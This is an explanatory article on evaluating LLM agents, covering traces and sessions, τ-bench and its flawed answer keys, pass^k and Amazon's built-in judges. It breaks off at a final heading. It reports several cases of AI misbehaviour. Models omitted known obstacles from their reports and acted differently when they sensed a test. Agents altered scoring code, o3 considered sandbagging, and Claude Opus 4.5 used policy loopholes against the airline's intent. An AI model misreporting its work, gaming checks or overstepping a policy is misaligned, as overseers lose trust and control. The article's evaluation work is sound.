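# How LLM agent systems are evaluated: whole sessions, reference answers and live monitoring

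## What is recorded and scored when an agent works

A large language model (LLM) produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is an LLM combined with the instructions, tools and control program that let it act over many steps, such as searching a database, editing a file or answering a customer. Evaluating an agent means finding out how well it does this work, either by running it on test problems or by examining records of what it did for real users. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a new version and to notice when a released one starts to fail.

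To evaluate a model that only answers questions, a tester can simply give it a prompt and check the response. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, this was the main method for earlier LLMs. It works less well for agents, because an agent takes a series of actions before its last message, and that message can read well even when the actions were wrong.

### The agent loop and a refund agent

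The control program, which Anthropic calls the agent harness, runs a loop. It sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, giving the tool's name and inputs. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message, and starts again if the user replies. Anthropic stresses that a score always measures the harness and the model together.

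For example, an online shop might use an agent with three tools to handle refunds. `lookup_order` returns the details of an order, `verify_identity` checks that the person writing is the buyer, and `issue_refund` sends the money and records the refund in the shop's database. Shop policy requires the identity check before any refund. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for her $38 back.

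Suppose the agent calls `lookup_order`, finds the kettle, calls `issue_refund` and politely tells the customer that $38 will reach her in three to five days. The message is accurate, and the database holds a refund for the right amount. But the final message doesn't show that the agent never called `verify_identity` and would have paid anyone who knew the order number.

Suppose the agent calls all three tools in the right order, but `issue_refund` returns a time-out error. The agent tells the customer that the refund has gone through, but the database contains no refund. Someone who read only the final message would pass this session, and so would a program that checked only the names of the tools.

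An agent's trajectory is the ordered steps it took, above all its tool calls. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The session without the identity check has an acceptable outcome despite a bad trajectory, while the session with the time-out has the right calls but a failed outcome. A tester who inspects only trajectories or only outcomes will therefore miss one of these failures.

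Anthropic generally advises testers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Its sample test for a refund agent still requires a call to `verify_identity`. This fits the advice if testers require only the steps that the policy demands and leave the rest to the agent. Skipping the identity check does harm even when the customer turns out to be genuine, while looking up the order twice does not.

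Current models show a similar gap between what they do and what they report. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's model for the hardest projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, meant for everyday work. The safety document for the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to the card's opening highlights, as relayed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

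"Known" here means that the model had run into the obstacle and left it out of its closing report. Someone who read the whole record could find the obstacle, but someone who scored only the closing report could not tell that the job was incomplete. OpenAI was testing its own models, and the finding is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on the company.

### Sessions, traces and spans

To score anything beyond the last message, a developer needs a record of the steps. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a service that scores agents from such records, and AWS's *Agent details*, part of its documentation, divides them into three levels:

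- A session groups the related interactions of one user or workflow, from the first request to the last response.
- A trace is the record of one request within the session and everything the agent did to answer it.
- A span is one recorded operation inside a trace, such as a single tool call or a single call to the model.

Anthropic uses "trace" differently, to mean the complete record of one attempt at a test problem, however many messages the user sends. It uses "transcript" and "trajectory" to mean the same thing. So a report that 2% of traces failed could mean 2% of whole conversations or 2% of individual requests, depending on which definition the writer uses.

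Whether an evaluator looks at a span, a trace or the whole session can change its verdict. Suppose the kettle's owner gives her order number and postcode in her first message. The agent looks up the order, verifies her identity and asks whether she would like a refund or a replacement. This is one trace with five spans, made up of three model calls and two tool calls. She chooses the refund, and in a second trace the agent calls `issue_refund` and confirms. The agent has followed the policy, but an evaluator that sees only the second trace finds a refund with no identity check before it and may well report a violation. Checking rules about permission or the sequence of actions often requires the whole session, while checking that the agent passed the right amount to `issue_refund` requires little more than one span and the order details.

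Many developers produce these records with OpenTelemetry, an open standard and a set of software libraries for recording what a program does while it runs. The libraries create a span when an operation starts and close it when the operation ends. Each span has a name, timings and its trace's identifier, and developers can attach other details, such as a tool's inputs and result. Evaluators can later score only what was recorded. If a span has only a name and timings, they can see that `issue_refund` ran but not how much it refunded.

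Agent frameworks write their records in different formats. AWS's *Evaluate agent performance with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* describes a service that accepts records from frameworks such as Strands and LangGraph, made with OpenTelemetry or with OpenInference, a related set of recording tools for AI applications. The service converts the records into one format and has a language model score them, using either AWS's built-in evaluators or the customer's own.

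Even a full trace may not show whether an action succeeded. In the session with the time-out, the span for `issue_refund` contains the error, so a careful reader can catch the agent's false statement. But if the tool had returned "request accepted" and the payment system had rejected the request an hour later, nothing in the trace would look wrong. An evaluator would have to query the database to score that outcome.

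### Why good steps do not guarantee a good session

Averaging the scores of individual steps is not enough, because an agent changes things as it works and its mistakes can, as Anthropic warns, "propagate and compound". If `lookup_order` fetches the wrong order, even a flawless call to `issue_refund` will refund the wrong item.

Small error rates per step can add up quickly over a session. Suppose a session takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the agent never repairs one. The whole session then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With twenty steps at 95% each, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 95% of twenty-step sessions to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

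Real agents break the assumption about repair, because they can try again after an error message or look up an order again after noticing a mismatched name. If *r* is the chance that an agent repairs an error before it does damage, the effective failure rate per step falls from (1 − *p*) to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). If the agent repairs half of its errors, the success rate over twenty steps rises from 36% to about 60%. If it repairs four in five, the success rate is about 82%. Two agents with the same error rate per step can therefore differ greatly in how many jobs they finish properly, and a score that counts errors without tracking repairs will not distinguish them.

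Errors at different steps are probably not independent either. They often cluster, because a confusing request can cause mistakes in one step after another. If 95% of steps are right, 95% of sessions could be flawless, with all the errors in the remaining 5%, or none could be, with exactly one error in every twenty-step session. Measuring how often the agent does its job therefore requires scoring whole sessions.

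### Tasks, trials and evaluators

Before release, testers write tasks, which Anthropic defines as single tests with defined inputs and success criteria. For the refund agent, the inputs might be a simulated customer with a broken kettle and a database containing order 4417. The criteria might be a successful identity check followed by a $38 refund recorded in the database.

Each attempt at a task is called a trial. Testers run several trials of each task because a model's output varies between runs, so an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. For an agent that deals with customers, testers may be interested in pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task.

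Trials count as separate evidence only if each starts from a clean environment. If the refund from the first trial stays in the database, a check on the second trial will pass even if the agent did nothing. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the file history left by earlier trials.

An evaluator, which Anthropic calls a "grader", scores a recorded session, trace or tool call. It can be code, a person, or a language model following written instructions, known as a judge. The comparison below follows Anthropic's guide and adds the refund agent.

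| Evaluator | Cost | Consistency | What it can assess in a refund session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Low | Same result every time on the same record | Whether the refund exists, whether `verify_identity` ran first, how many turns the session took |
| Judge | Higher than code, low enough to use at scale | Can vary between runs; needs checking against human scores | Whether the agent explained the decision clearly and stuck to the policy it had looked up |
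| Person | High, and slow | Reviewers tire and disagree with one another | Whether an unusual case deserved a refund at all; whether the judge's scores are sound |

Code is well suited to checking exact criteria, but it can still score an agent wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scoring code rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After fixes, the model scored 95%. The second run also used a less restrictive harness, which may explain part of the rise, but the first score still greatly understated what the model could do.

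LLM judges handle correct answers in an unexpected form better than code does, and they can score qualities such as tone that code can hardly measure. But somebody has to check the judge. Anthropic recommends comparing its scores closely with those of human experts, asking it about one quality at a time, and letting it answer "Unknown" when the record doesn't contain enough information to decide.

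Most tests of agents mix these methods. Anthropic's sample refund test uses a judge to score empathy, clarity and faithfulness to the policy. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund is processed, and the agent made three required tool calls and took no more than ten turns. Unless the test also fixes the order of the calls, an agent could send the money before verifying the customer and still pass.

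The tester must then combine the scores. One option is to require every check to pass. Another is to add up weighted scores and set a threshold. This gives credit for partial success, which is useful for tracking progress. Anthropic, for example, considers an agent that verifies the customer but fails to process the refund better than one that fails at once. But a threshold can be dangerous as a condition for release, since a courteous, clear and fast agent might score enough points to pass without checking the customer's identity. If a rule must never be broken, breaking it should fail the session regardless of the other scores.

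### Before release and on live traffic

Scoring an agent before release is practical because the tester controls the situation. She knows what is in the database and what should be there at the end, she can repeat the task after every change to the agent, and no customer suffers if it fails. Anthropic warns that these tests can create false confidence when the problems do not resemble what users ask for. The agent may also behave differently in a test. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was under evaluation. If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, its scores before release will be too high.

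Live sessions include requests that nobody anticipated. In online evaluation, a service continuously scores a sample of these sessions; AWS lets developers choose what percentage of sessions or traces to score. But any failure it finds has already reached a customer, and live requests arrive without an expected answer. Code can still check whether `verify_identity` came before `issue_refund`, because that rule is the same for every customer. But a judge model or a person has to decide, using only what the session contains, whether a customer deserved a refund for a kettle she may have dropped herself.

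Developers can also use what they learn from live sessions in testing. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. For example, if an agent paid a stranger in a live session, developers can turn that session into a task by restoring the database to its earlier state and making the identity check a condition of passing. Every later version of the agent then has to pass that task.

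## τ-bench: scoring a conversation by what it changed

A test task needs a reference, an expected result to compare the session with. For an agent that changes a database, a simple reference is the database as it should look afterwards. τ-bench ("tau-bench", for tool-agent-user) is a benchmark, or shared set of test tasks, that scores customer service agents this way. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced it in *τ-bench* (2024), with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. They worked at Sierra, which builds customer service agents and has since released two further versions of the benchmark.

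### One retail task from start to finish

The shop's database holds 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database. It also receives a written policy that requires the customer's confirmation before any return and lets the agent return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.

A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction hidden from the agent. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very brief. The model playing her receives the conversation but not the agent's tool calls.

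A competent agent might find her account from her name and postcode, look up the order and the prices, and notice that the policy doesn't allow both a return and an exchange. It tells her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She chooses the return and confirms it. The agent then calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's ID and her credit card. When the simulated customer has nothing more to ask, it sends a stop signal and the scoring program runs.

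The reference for this task is that one call and the two amounts. The program checks whether the final database is identical to the one the call should produce, and whether the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives 0 or 1, and the task's score is their product. If the agent returned the right bottle but never mentioned the second amount, it would score 0.

### What the comparison accepts and what it misses

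The agent can look up the products in any sequence, check the order twice or use any wording in its messages and still pass. An evaluator that compared all the agent's tool calls with an expected sequence might penalise such harmless differences.

This freedom depends on each task having only one correct final database. If the instruction didn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different card in each trial, and a correct agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and removed ambiguities until they could find no more. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never completed.

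The comparison would catch only one of the two faulty refund sessions from the previous section. The session with the time-out fails because the database contains no refund. The session in which the agent skipped `verify_identity` passes, since the final database is the same as if the agent had run the check. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm.

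The text check is also crude, since an agent that swapped Mei Davis's two amounts would still have mentioned both. When the agent should refuse a request, the expected database is unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass the database check.

A high score may not show that the agent used the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate in retail fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Most of the retail rules are close to common sense. In the airline domain, where the rules are less intuitive, removing the policy lowered the success rate by 22.4 percentage points, to 10.8%.

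### Measuring consistency with pass^k

Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k because a customer service agent should succeed in every attempt. To estimate it, testers run each task *n* times, count the successes, *c*, and calculate:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The bottom of the fraction is the number of possible sets of *k* trials from the *n*, and the top is the number of those sets that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight trials and *k* = 3, then 20 of the 56 sets contain only successes, so the estimate is about 36%.

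Cubing the success rate gives 0.75³, or about 42%, which is how Anthropic's guide illustrates pass^k. This is correct if the agent's true success rate is known to be 75%. But six out of eight is only an estimate, and raising an estimate to a power gives too high an answer on average. Suppose the true rate is 50% and a tester runs two trials. The chance that both succeed is 25%. The observed rate will be 0%, 50% or 100%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so its square averages 37.5%. The formula above gives 1 when both trials succeed and 0 otherwise, so its average is 25%, which matches the true chance.

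A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and its estimate for a task is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With only two failures in eight trials, any three trials must include a success, so pass@3 is 100%, compared with 36% for pass^3. pass@k suits a programming tool that can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but not a customer service agent that gets only one attempt at handling a refund request.

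pass^k also separates agents with the same average. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^3 of 75%. An agent with a 75% chance on every task has a pass^3 of 42%.

### The 2024 results and a customer with tools

In 2024, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of retail trials and 35.2% of airline trials. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 20.0% and 10.8%. GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail, its average chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, was just under 25%, which Yao and colleagues took as a sign of inconsistency. GPT-4o was inconsistent, but it must also have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, because a 61.2% chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of only about 2%.

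The τ-bench paper attributes 36 retail failures to the agent. In a little over half of them, the agent used a wrong tool input or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter it took the wrong kind of action, and in the rest it completed only part of a longer request.

In the original benchmark the customer could only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers have tools of their own. Suppose a customer's mobile data has stopped working. The agent can enable roaming on her account, but only she can turn off airplane mode on her simulated phone, so the agent has to talk her through it.

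These tasks are built from small parts. Each part has one function that creates a fault, such as turning on airplane mode, one that repairs it and one that checks the repair. A program combined the parts into 2,285 tasks, of which 114 were selected. The program confirmed that each task's checks passed only after all the repairs, so every task has a solution known to work. Scoring is looser than in retail because the final state only has to satisfy the checks, for example that the phone has service.

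GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of telecom trials, compared with 74% in retail and 56% in airline. To find out why, Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools. Success rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in guiding another person through the repair.

Barres and colleagues also checked the simulated customers by having two people read each of 200 conversations. The customer made an error in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Some errors were harmless, but others made the task impossible, in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. They attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

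Such errors sharply lower pass^k. If the simulated customer spoils 13% of trials at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^1 of 87% and a pass^5 of only about 50%. Better models may play the customer more reliably, but scores obtained with different simulated customers aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, reports telecom scores of about 98% for that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Claude Opus 4.1 as the customer with extra instructions to avoid known errors.

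### Wrong answer keys

The reference can also be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page from a project on agent reliability, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The project also scores agents on the other 26 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The highest success rate among 13 agents is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on those 26.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined the airline and retail tasks one by one in *SABER*, a study done at Amazon. In one airline task, the reference included a $150 certificate for a delayed passenger. The policy allows such a certificate only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and this passenger wanted neither. An agent that followed the policy therefore failed. In a retail task, the expected action was to exchange an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids. Another airline reference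 gave the wrong names for two passengers.

Many instructions were also too vague to have one correct outcome, even though the original authors had checked them. Cuadron and colleagues counted 31 of these in the airline domain and 53 in retail. In some, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the reference accepts only one. They estimate that such faults limited scores to about 70% for the airline and 92% for retail.

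If the faults lowered every model's score equally, the benchmark could still rank models. They didn't. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the references, clarified the instructions and ran three models on both versions of the airline tasks:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

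GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The scores are averages of three runs on 50 tasks, so small differences mean little, but a gain of more than 33 points is too large to dismiss as noise. A company choosing a model by the original scores would have picked the wrong one for these tasks.

### The loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found

In another airline problem, it is more debatable whether the reference was wrong. In several tasks, the simulated customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the expected response is a refusal. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 instead found two ways to give customers what they wanted. One was to cancel the reservation and make a new one, on the grounds that this was not a modification. The other was to upgrade the ticket to a higher cabin class, which the policy allowed even for basic economy, and then change the flight,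 as the policy allowed for the higher class. Sometimes it then moved the customer back to the lower class.

The model seems to have acted out of sympathy. When one customer needed to travel after a death in the family, its reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". But the final database contained a booking that the reference did not, so the model failed.

The reference may well have been at fault, because the policy as written allowed each step. In the main illustration in Yao and colleagues' original paper, an agent declines to change a basic economy ticket but offers to cancel and rebook it because the customer bought it less than 24 hours earlier. Anthropic's guide recommends writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and experts could easily disagree about this one.

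An airline that forbids changes to its cheapest tickets presumably doesn't want agents to make those changes in two steps either. Anthropic's guide calls the result a better solution for the user, but the airline's interests count too. The system card is more critical and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

The reference was wrong as a test of rule-following, because nothing in the policy indicated that its designers wanted a refusal in every case. The agent's behaviour could still be wrong for a real airline. An employee who noticed such a gap might ask a supervisor before using it, and τ-bench agents can transfer a customer to a human. When Anthropic added a sentence explaining that the policy was meant to rule out every way of changing the flight, the model stopped using the loopholes. Its earlier behaviour apparently came from misunderstanding what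 the airline wanted, not from unwillingness to comply.

Anthropic also corrected these and other faults in the airline tasks. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 70% to 77.4%. Both original scores were almost exactly at the ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues estimated, and the corrections revealed a gap of about ten points between the models. Amazon's separate audit supports the diagnosis, which eases the suspicion normally due when a company edits a test and its newest model improves most. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

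### What reading the logs reveals

People found all of these faults by reading what the agents had done. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this should be a standard part of testing. They define a log as the full record of a test run, including the agent's instructions, its reasoning and tool calls, and the scoring. They read hundreds of published logs and collected findings from other evaluators, then sorted the problems by the conclusion each one undermines.

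| Conclusion drawn from a score | Problems found in logs |
|---|---|
| The agent has the ability that the benchmark measures | Agents found the answers online, copied a repair from a program's later history or altered the scoring code. Others failed because of missing tools, scoring bugs or refusals. |
| The agent will be useful in practice | Time limits cut off slow but capable agents, and pop-ups blocked web agents. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. |
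| The agent is safe to use | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Nearly 40% of successful tasks in one test of web agents involved a policy violation. |

Some of these problems don't show up in the outcome. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, considered deliberately underperforming on a test but then answered honestly, so it got the same score as a model that had never considered underperforming.

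Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated their method on τ-bench's airline tasks, using runs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. They then wrote a procedure for two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received the policy, the log and the expected answer for each failed run. The procedure told the judges to attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy, reasonably met the customer's request, and failed because of a fault in the task. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

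They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or scoring errors, including a cabin upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. Removing these tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These two averages imply that pass^5 on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%. Agents sometimes passed a faulty task, but almost never five times in a row, so ambiguous tasks lower pass^5 more than they lower the single-run pass rate. The corrected figure may be a little too high, because the researchers searched for undeserved failures and skipped every run that had passed. They could have missed a task that rewarded the wrong behaviour.

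The list of faulty tasks seems reliable. Kirgis and colleagues learned of the Amazon audit only after finishing their own, and the two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The judge models flagged 35 and 33 tasks, including many that the researchers considered sound.

Kirgis and colleagues also studied how the agents failed. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. The researchers used a judge model to find cases in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. The database check had already scored those sessions zero, but it also scores a session zero when the agent merely forgets a suitcase. An airline would care about the difference, because real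 customers soon learn which agents they can talk into a refund. Thirteen tasks are too few to measure the gap between the models precisely, but it is large enough to matter when choosing one.

Even with better benchmarks, people would still need to read logs. Careful construction clearly helps, as the automatically checked telecom tasks show, but Yao and colleagues were careful too, and they missed faults in about half of their airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that designers can't foresee every route a capable agent will take.

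Kirgis and colleagues argue against the view that only results matter, because a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may not work there. For example, an agent that copied a repair from a program's history would be stuck on a new bug.

The stronger objections are that long logs are expensive to process and that the judge models reading them make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than doing the agent's job, and that people learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. Their case study supports a modest version of this claim, since the judge models found nearly all the faulty tasks but people had to discard the false alarms.

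### Steps that change the environment

Cuadron and colleagues divided steps into those that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking, and those that only gather information. For each session, they counted the steps of each kind and compared the counts with those from a successful session on the same task. They used logistic regression to estimate how each extra or missing step affected the odds of success.

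For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing step cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing information-gathering step cut them by 19%. For GPT-5 on the retail tasks, the figures were 65% and 1%. Yet state-changing steps made up only 14% to 18% of all steps.

Part of this result follows from how τ-bench scores conversations. The database must match the expected state exactly, so an extra refund guarantees failure, while an extra search doesn't change the database. The analysis also compares only the number of steps, so cancelling the wrong booking would count the same as cancelling the right one.

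An experiment with SABER, the safeguard the paper is named after, gives better evidence. Before the agent changes anything, SABER reminds it of the important rules, restates the proposed action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. It also trims old parts of the conversation. On the corrected airline tasks, SABER raised Qwen3-Thinking's score from 58.5% to 78.2%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.1% to 80.3% and GPT-5's from 78.9% to 82.0%. On the corrected retail tasks, however, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 82.3% to 81.0%.

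State-changing steps are therefore a sensible place to start reading and to put safeguards. But a reader who looked only at those steps would see the kettle refund and miss that the agent never checked the customer's identity, because an identity check doesn't change the database.

### τ³-bench and current scores

Sierra announced a third version of the benchmark in *𝜏³-Bench* (March 2026). The new version adds voice calls and a banking domain. Sierra credits Amazon's audit and contributions from Anthropic for many corrections to the older tasks. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), a copy packaged for automated testing, contains 375 tasks across the airline, retail, telecom and banking domains.

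The voice tests simulate accents, background noise, poor connections and customers who interrupt. Voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks under these conditions, compared with about 54% for text models that don't reason before answering and 85% for those that do. Mishearing one letter of a name or email address could make a call fail, because the agent then couldn't verify the customer.

The bank's agent has to work from 698 internal documents. To handle a disputed payment, it may need to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, using tools that only the documents mention. Scoring still depends on the final database. At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. When Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed, the best result was 40%, so the tasks were hard even without the search.

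Scores have since roughly doubled. As of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max is first with 51.3% on the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.6 has 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 has 50.5%, so the three models are too close to rank with any confidence.

The firm also combines several benchmarks into an index of model ability. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom tasks in that index with the banking ones, which separated the leading models better. In September it replaced the banking tasks too, saying that its latest changes to the index would bring it closer to real work, make it harder to game and leave more room for improvement. The new test, AutomationBench-AA, has 657 private tasks that involve several business applications. An agent earns partial credit for each objective it completes, but breaking any of a task's safety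 rules reduces its score for that task to zero. GPT-6 Astra leads with 68.5%, though it completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of tasks.

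## Amazon's built-in evaluators: scoring sessions, responses and tool calls

τ-bench can compare databases because its designers wrote every task and know how each one should end. A company that wants to score last week's real conversations has no such answer key. Amazon, Microsoft and others therefore offer ready-made judges that need only the record of a session. Amazon's set is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations, the AWS service that scores agents from their traces. When the service left its preview stage on 31 March 2026 it had 13 built-in evaluators, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) groups into response quality, safety, task completion and tool use.

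### From a recorded session to a score

The service first rebuilds the conversation from the recorded spans. According to AWS's *Evaluate any agent framework with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*, it reads spans for whole requests (the user's message and the agent's final reply), single model calls (the input messages and the reply) and tool calls (name, inputs and result). It ignores other spans, such as those from safety filters. If a shop ran its identity check in a filter instead of as a tool, the record given to the judges would probably omit the check.

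The service then inserts the conversation into a prompt template, a set of written instructions with gaps. AWS's *Create evaluator* lists what can fill the gaps when customers write their own judges:

| Level | Unit scored | What the judge can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The whole session | Every user message, response and tool call, and the list of available tools |
| Trace | One response | All earlier turns, the current request and its tool calls, and the response |
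| Tool call | One call | All earlier turns, the current request, any calls already made for it, the call itself, and the list of available tools |

The level mainly determines where the judge's record of the session ends. In the two-trace version of the kettle session, the agent verified the customer in the first trace and sent the refund in the second. A judge scoring the second response also receives the first trace, so it should not report a missing identity check, but it receives nothing from after that response. If the customer wrote back that the refund had gone to the wrong card, the score for the second response would not change, and only a session-level judge could take her complaint into account.

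The judge writes its reasoning before its score. Because a language model produces text in order, the score can draw on that reasoning, but not on an explanation written afterwards. The developer gets back a label, a number and the explanation. A sample result in AWS's *Evaluation Quickstart* gives a response a Helpfulness score of 0.83 with the label "Very Helpful", followed by a short justification.

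If a customer makes five requests in a session and the agent makes eight tool calls, running all 13 evaluators produces 67 scores: one for the session, 50 for the responses and 16 for the tool calls.

### The 13 evaluators

The table follows the official list in AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator*.

| Level | Purpose | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Task completion | Goal Success Rate: did the conversation meet the user's goals? |
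| Trace | Response quality | Helpfulness: was the response useful to the user?<br>Correctness: are its facts accurate?<br>Faithfulness: does the available context support it?<br>Response Relevance: does it address the query?<br>Coherence: is it logically structured?<br>Conciseness: is it brief without leaving out key information?<br>Instruction Following: did the agent obey its system instructions?<br>Refusal: did the agent evade or decline the question? |
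| Trace | Safety | Harmfulness: is there harmful content?<br>Stereotyping: does the response generalise about groups of people? |
| Tool call | Tool use | Tool Selection Accuracy: was this the right tool?<br>Tool Parameter Accuracy: did the agent fill in the inputs correctly? |

AWS's *Build reliable AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* also names Context Relevance, which would make 14, although the same article counts 13.

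Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source framework for building agents, has evaluators with the same names, and its documentation describes the questions and scales they use. The sample score of 0.83 matches a value on its Helpfulness scale, though the two products' prompts may differ in detail.

**Goal success.** The Strands judge receives the whole conversation and the list of tools, infers what the user wanted, and answers yes only if the agent achieved all of it. In one of the documentation's examples, a user asks for a flight to Los Angeles, and the verdict is no because the agent finds several and asks whether to book one, but hasn't booked anything. This standard is strict but easy to interpret. A bigger difficulty is that the judge scores the session against the user's goals, even when the agent should refuse. If a stranger asks for the kettle refund, the session meets the user's goal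 if the agent grants it, but not if the agent rightly turns the stranger away. Developers can replace the inferred goals with written assertions.

The **Helpfulness** judge rates one response from the user's point of view, on seven evenly spaced grades from "Not helpful at all" (0) to "Above and beyond" (1). Strands Agents illustrates the grades with a user who has forgotten her password. A response that says she can reset it through the login page scores 0.667, one that gives four clear steps scores 0.833, and one that adds password tips and an offer of further help scores 1. Longer answers score higher in these examples, and AWS warns that Helpfulness and Conciseness often conflict.

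To score **faithfulness**, the judge checks one response against the conversation so far. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* has five grades, from "Not At All" (0) to "Completely Yes" (1). It should catch the refund session with the time-out, because the tool's error contradicts what the agent told the customer. But if the database listed the $38 kettle at $83 by mistake, an agent that repeated that price would be faithful and still wrong. Correctness is meant to cover such cases, but without an expected answer the judge has only the conversation and its general knowledge, and neither contains the kettle's true price.

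The Strands version also counts any Faithfulness score of 0.5 or more as a pass, and 0.5 means the response mixes supported and unsupported statements. A shop would probably want a higher passing score for messages about money.

**Tool selection.** For each tool call, the judge receives the conversation up to that point and the available tools, and answers yes or no to whether the call was justified. A premature call counts as a no. Strands Agents lists detecting missing calls among the evaluator's uses, but the evaluator scores only calls that the agent made. A missing identity check can therefore show up only indirectly, when the judge finds the refund call premature. If an agent announced a refund without calling any tool, the evaluator would have nothing to score.

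**Tool parameters.** The judge also gives a yes-or-no verdict on the inputs to each call. According to Strands Agents, it tries to trace every input back to the conversation to catch values the agent invented or wrongly inferred. A refund of $38 on order 4417 passes because the customer supplied the order number and `lookup_order` returned the price. AWS advises developers to fix low tool selection scores first, because correct inputs to the wrong tool are of little use.

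### Evaluators for skills

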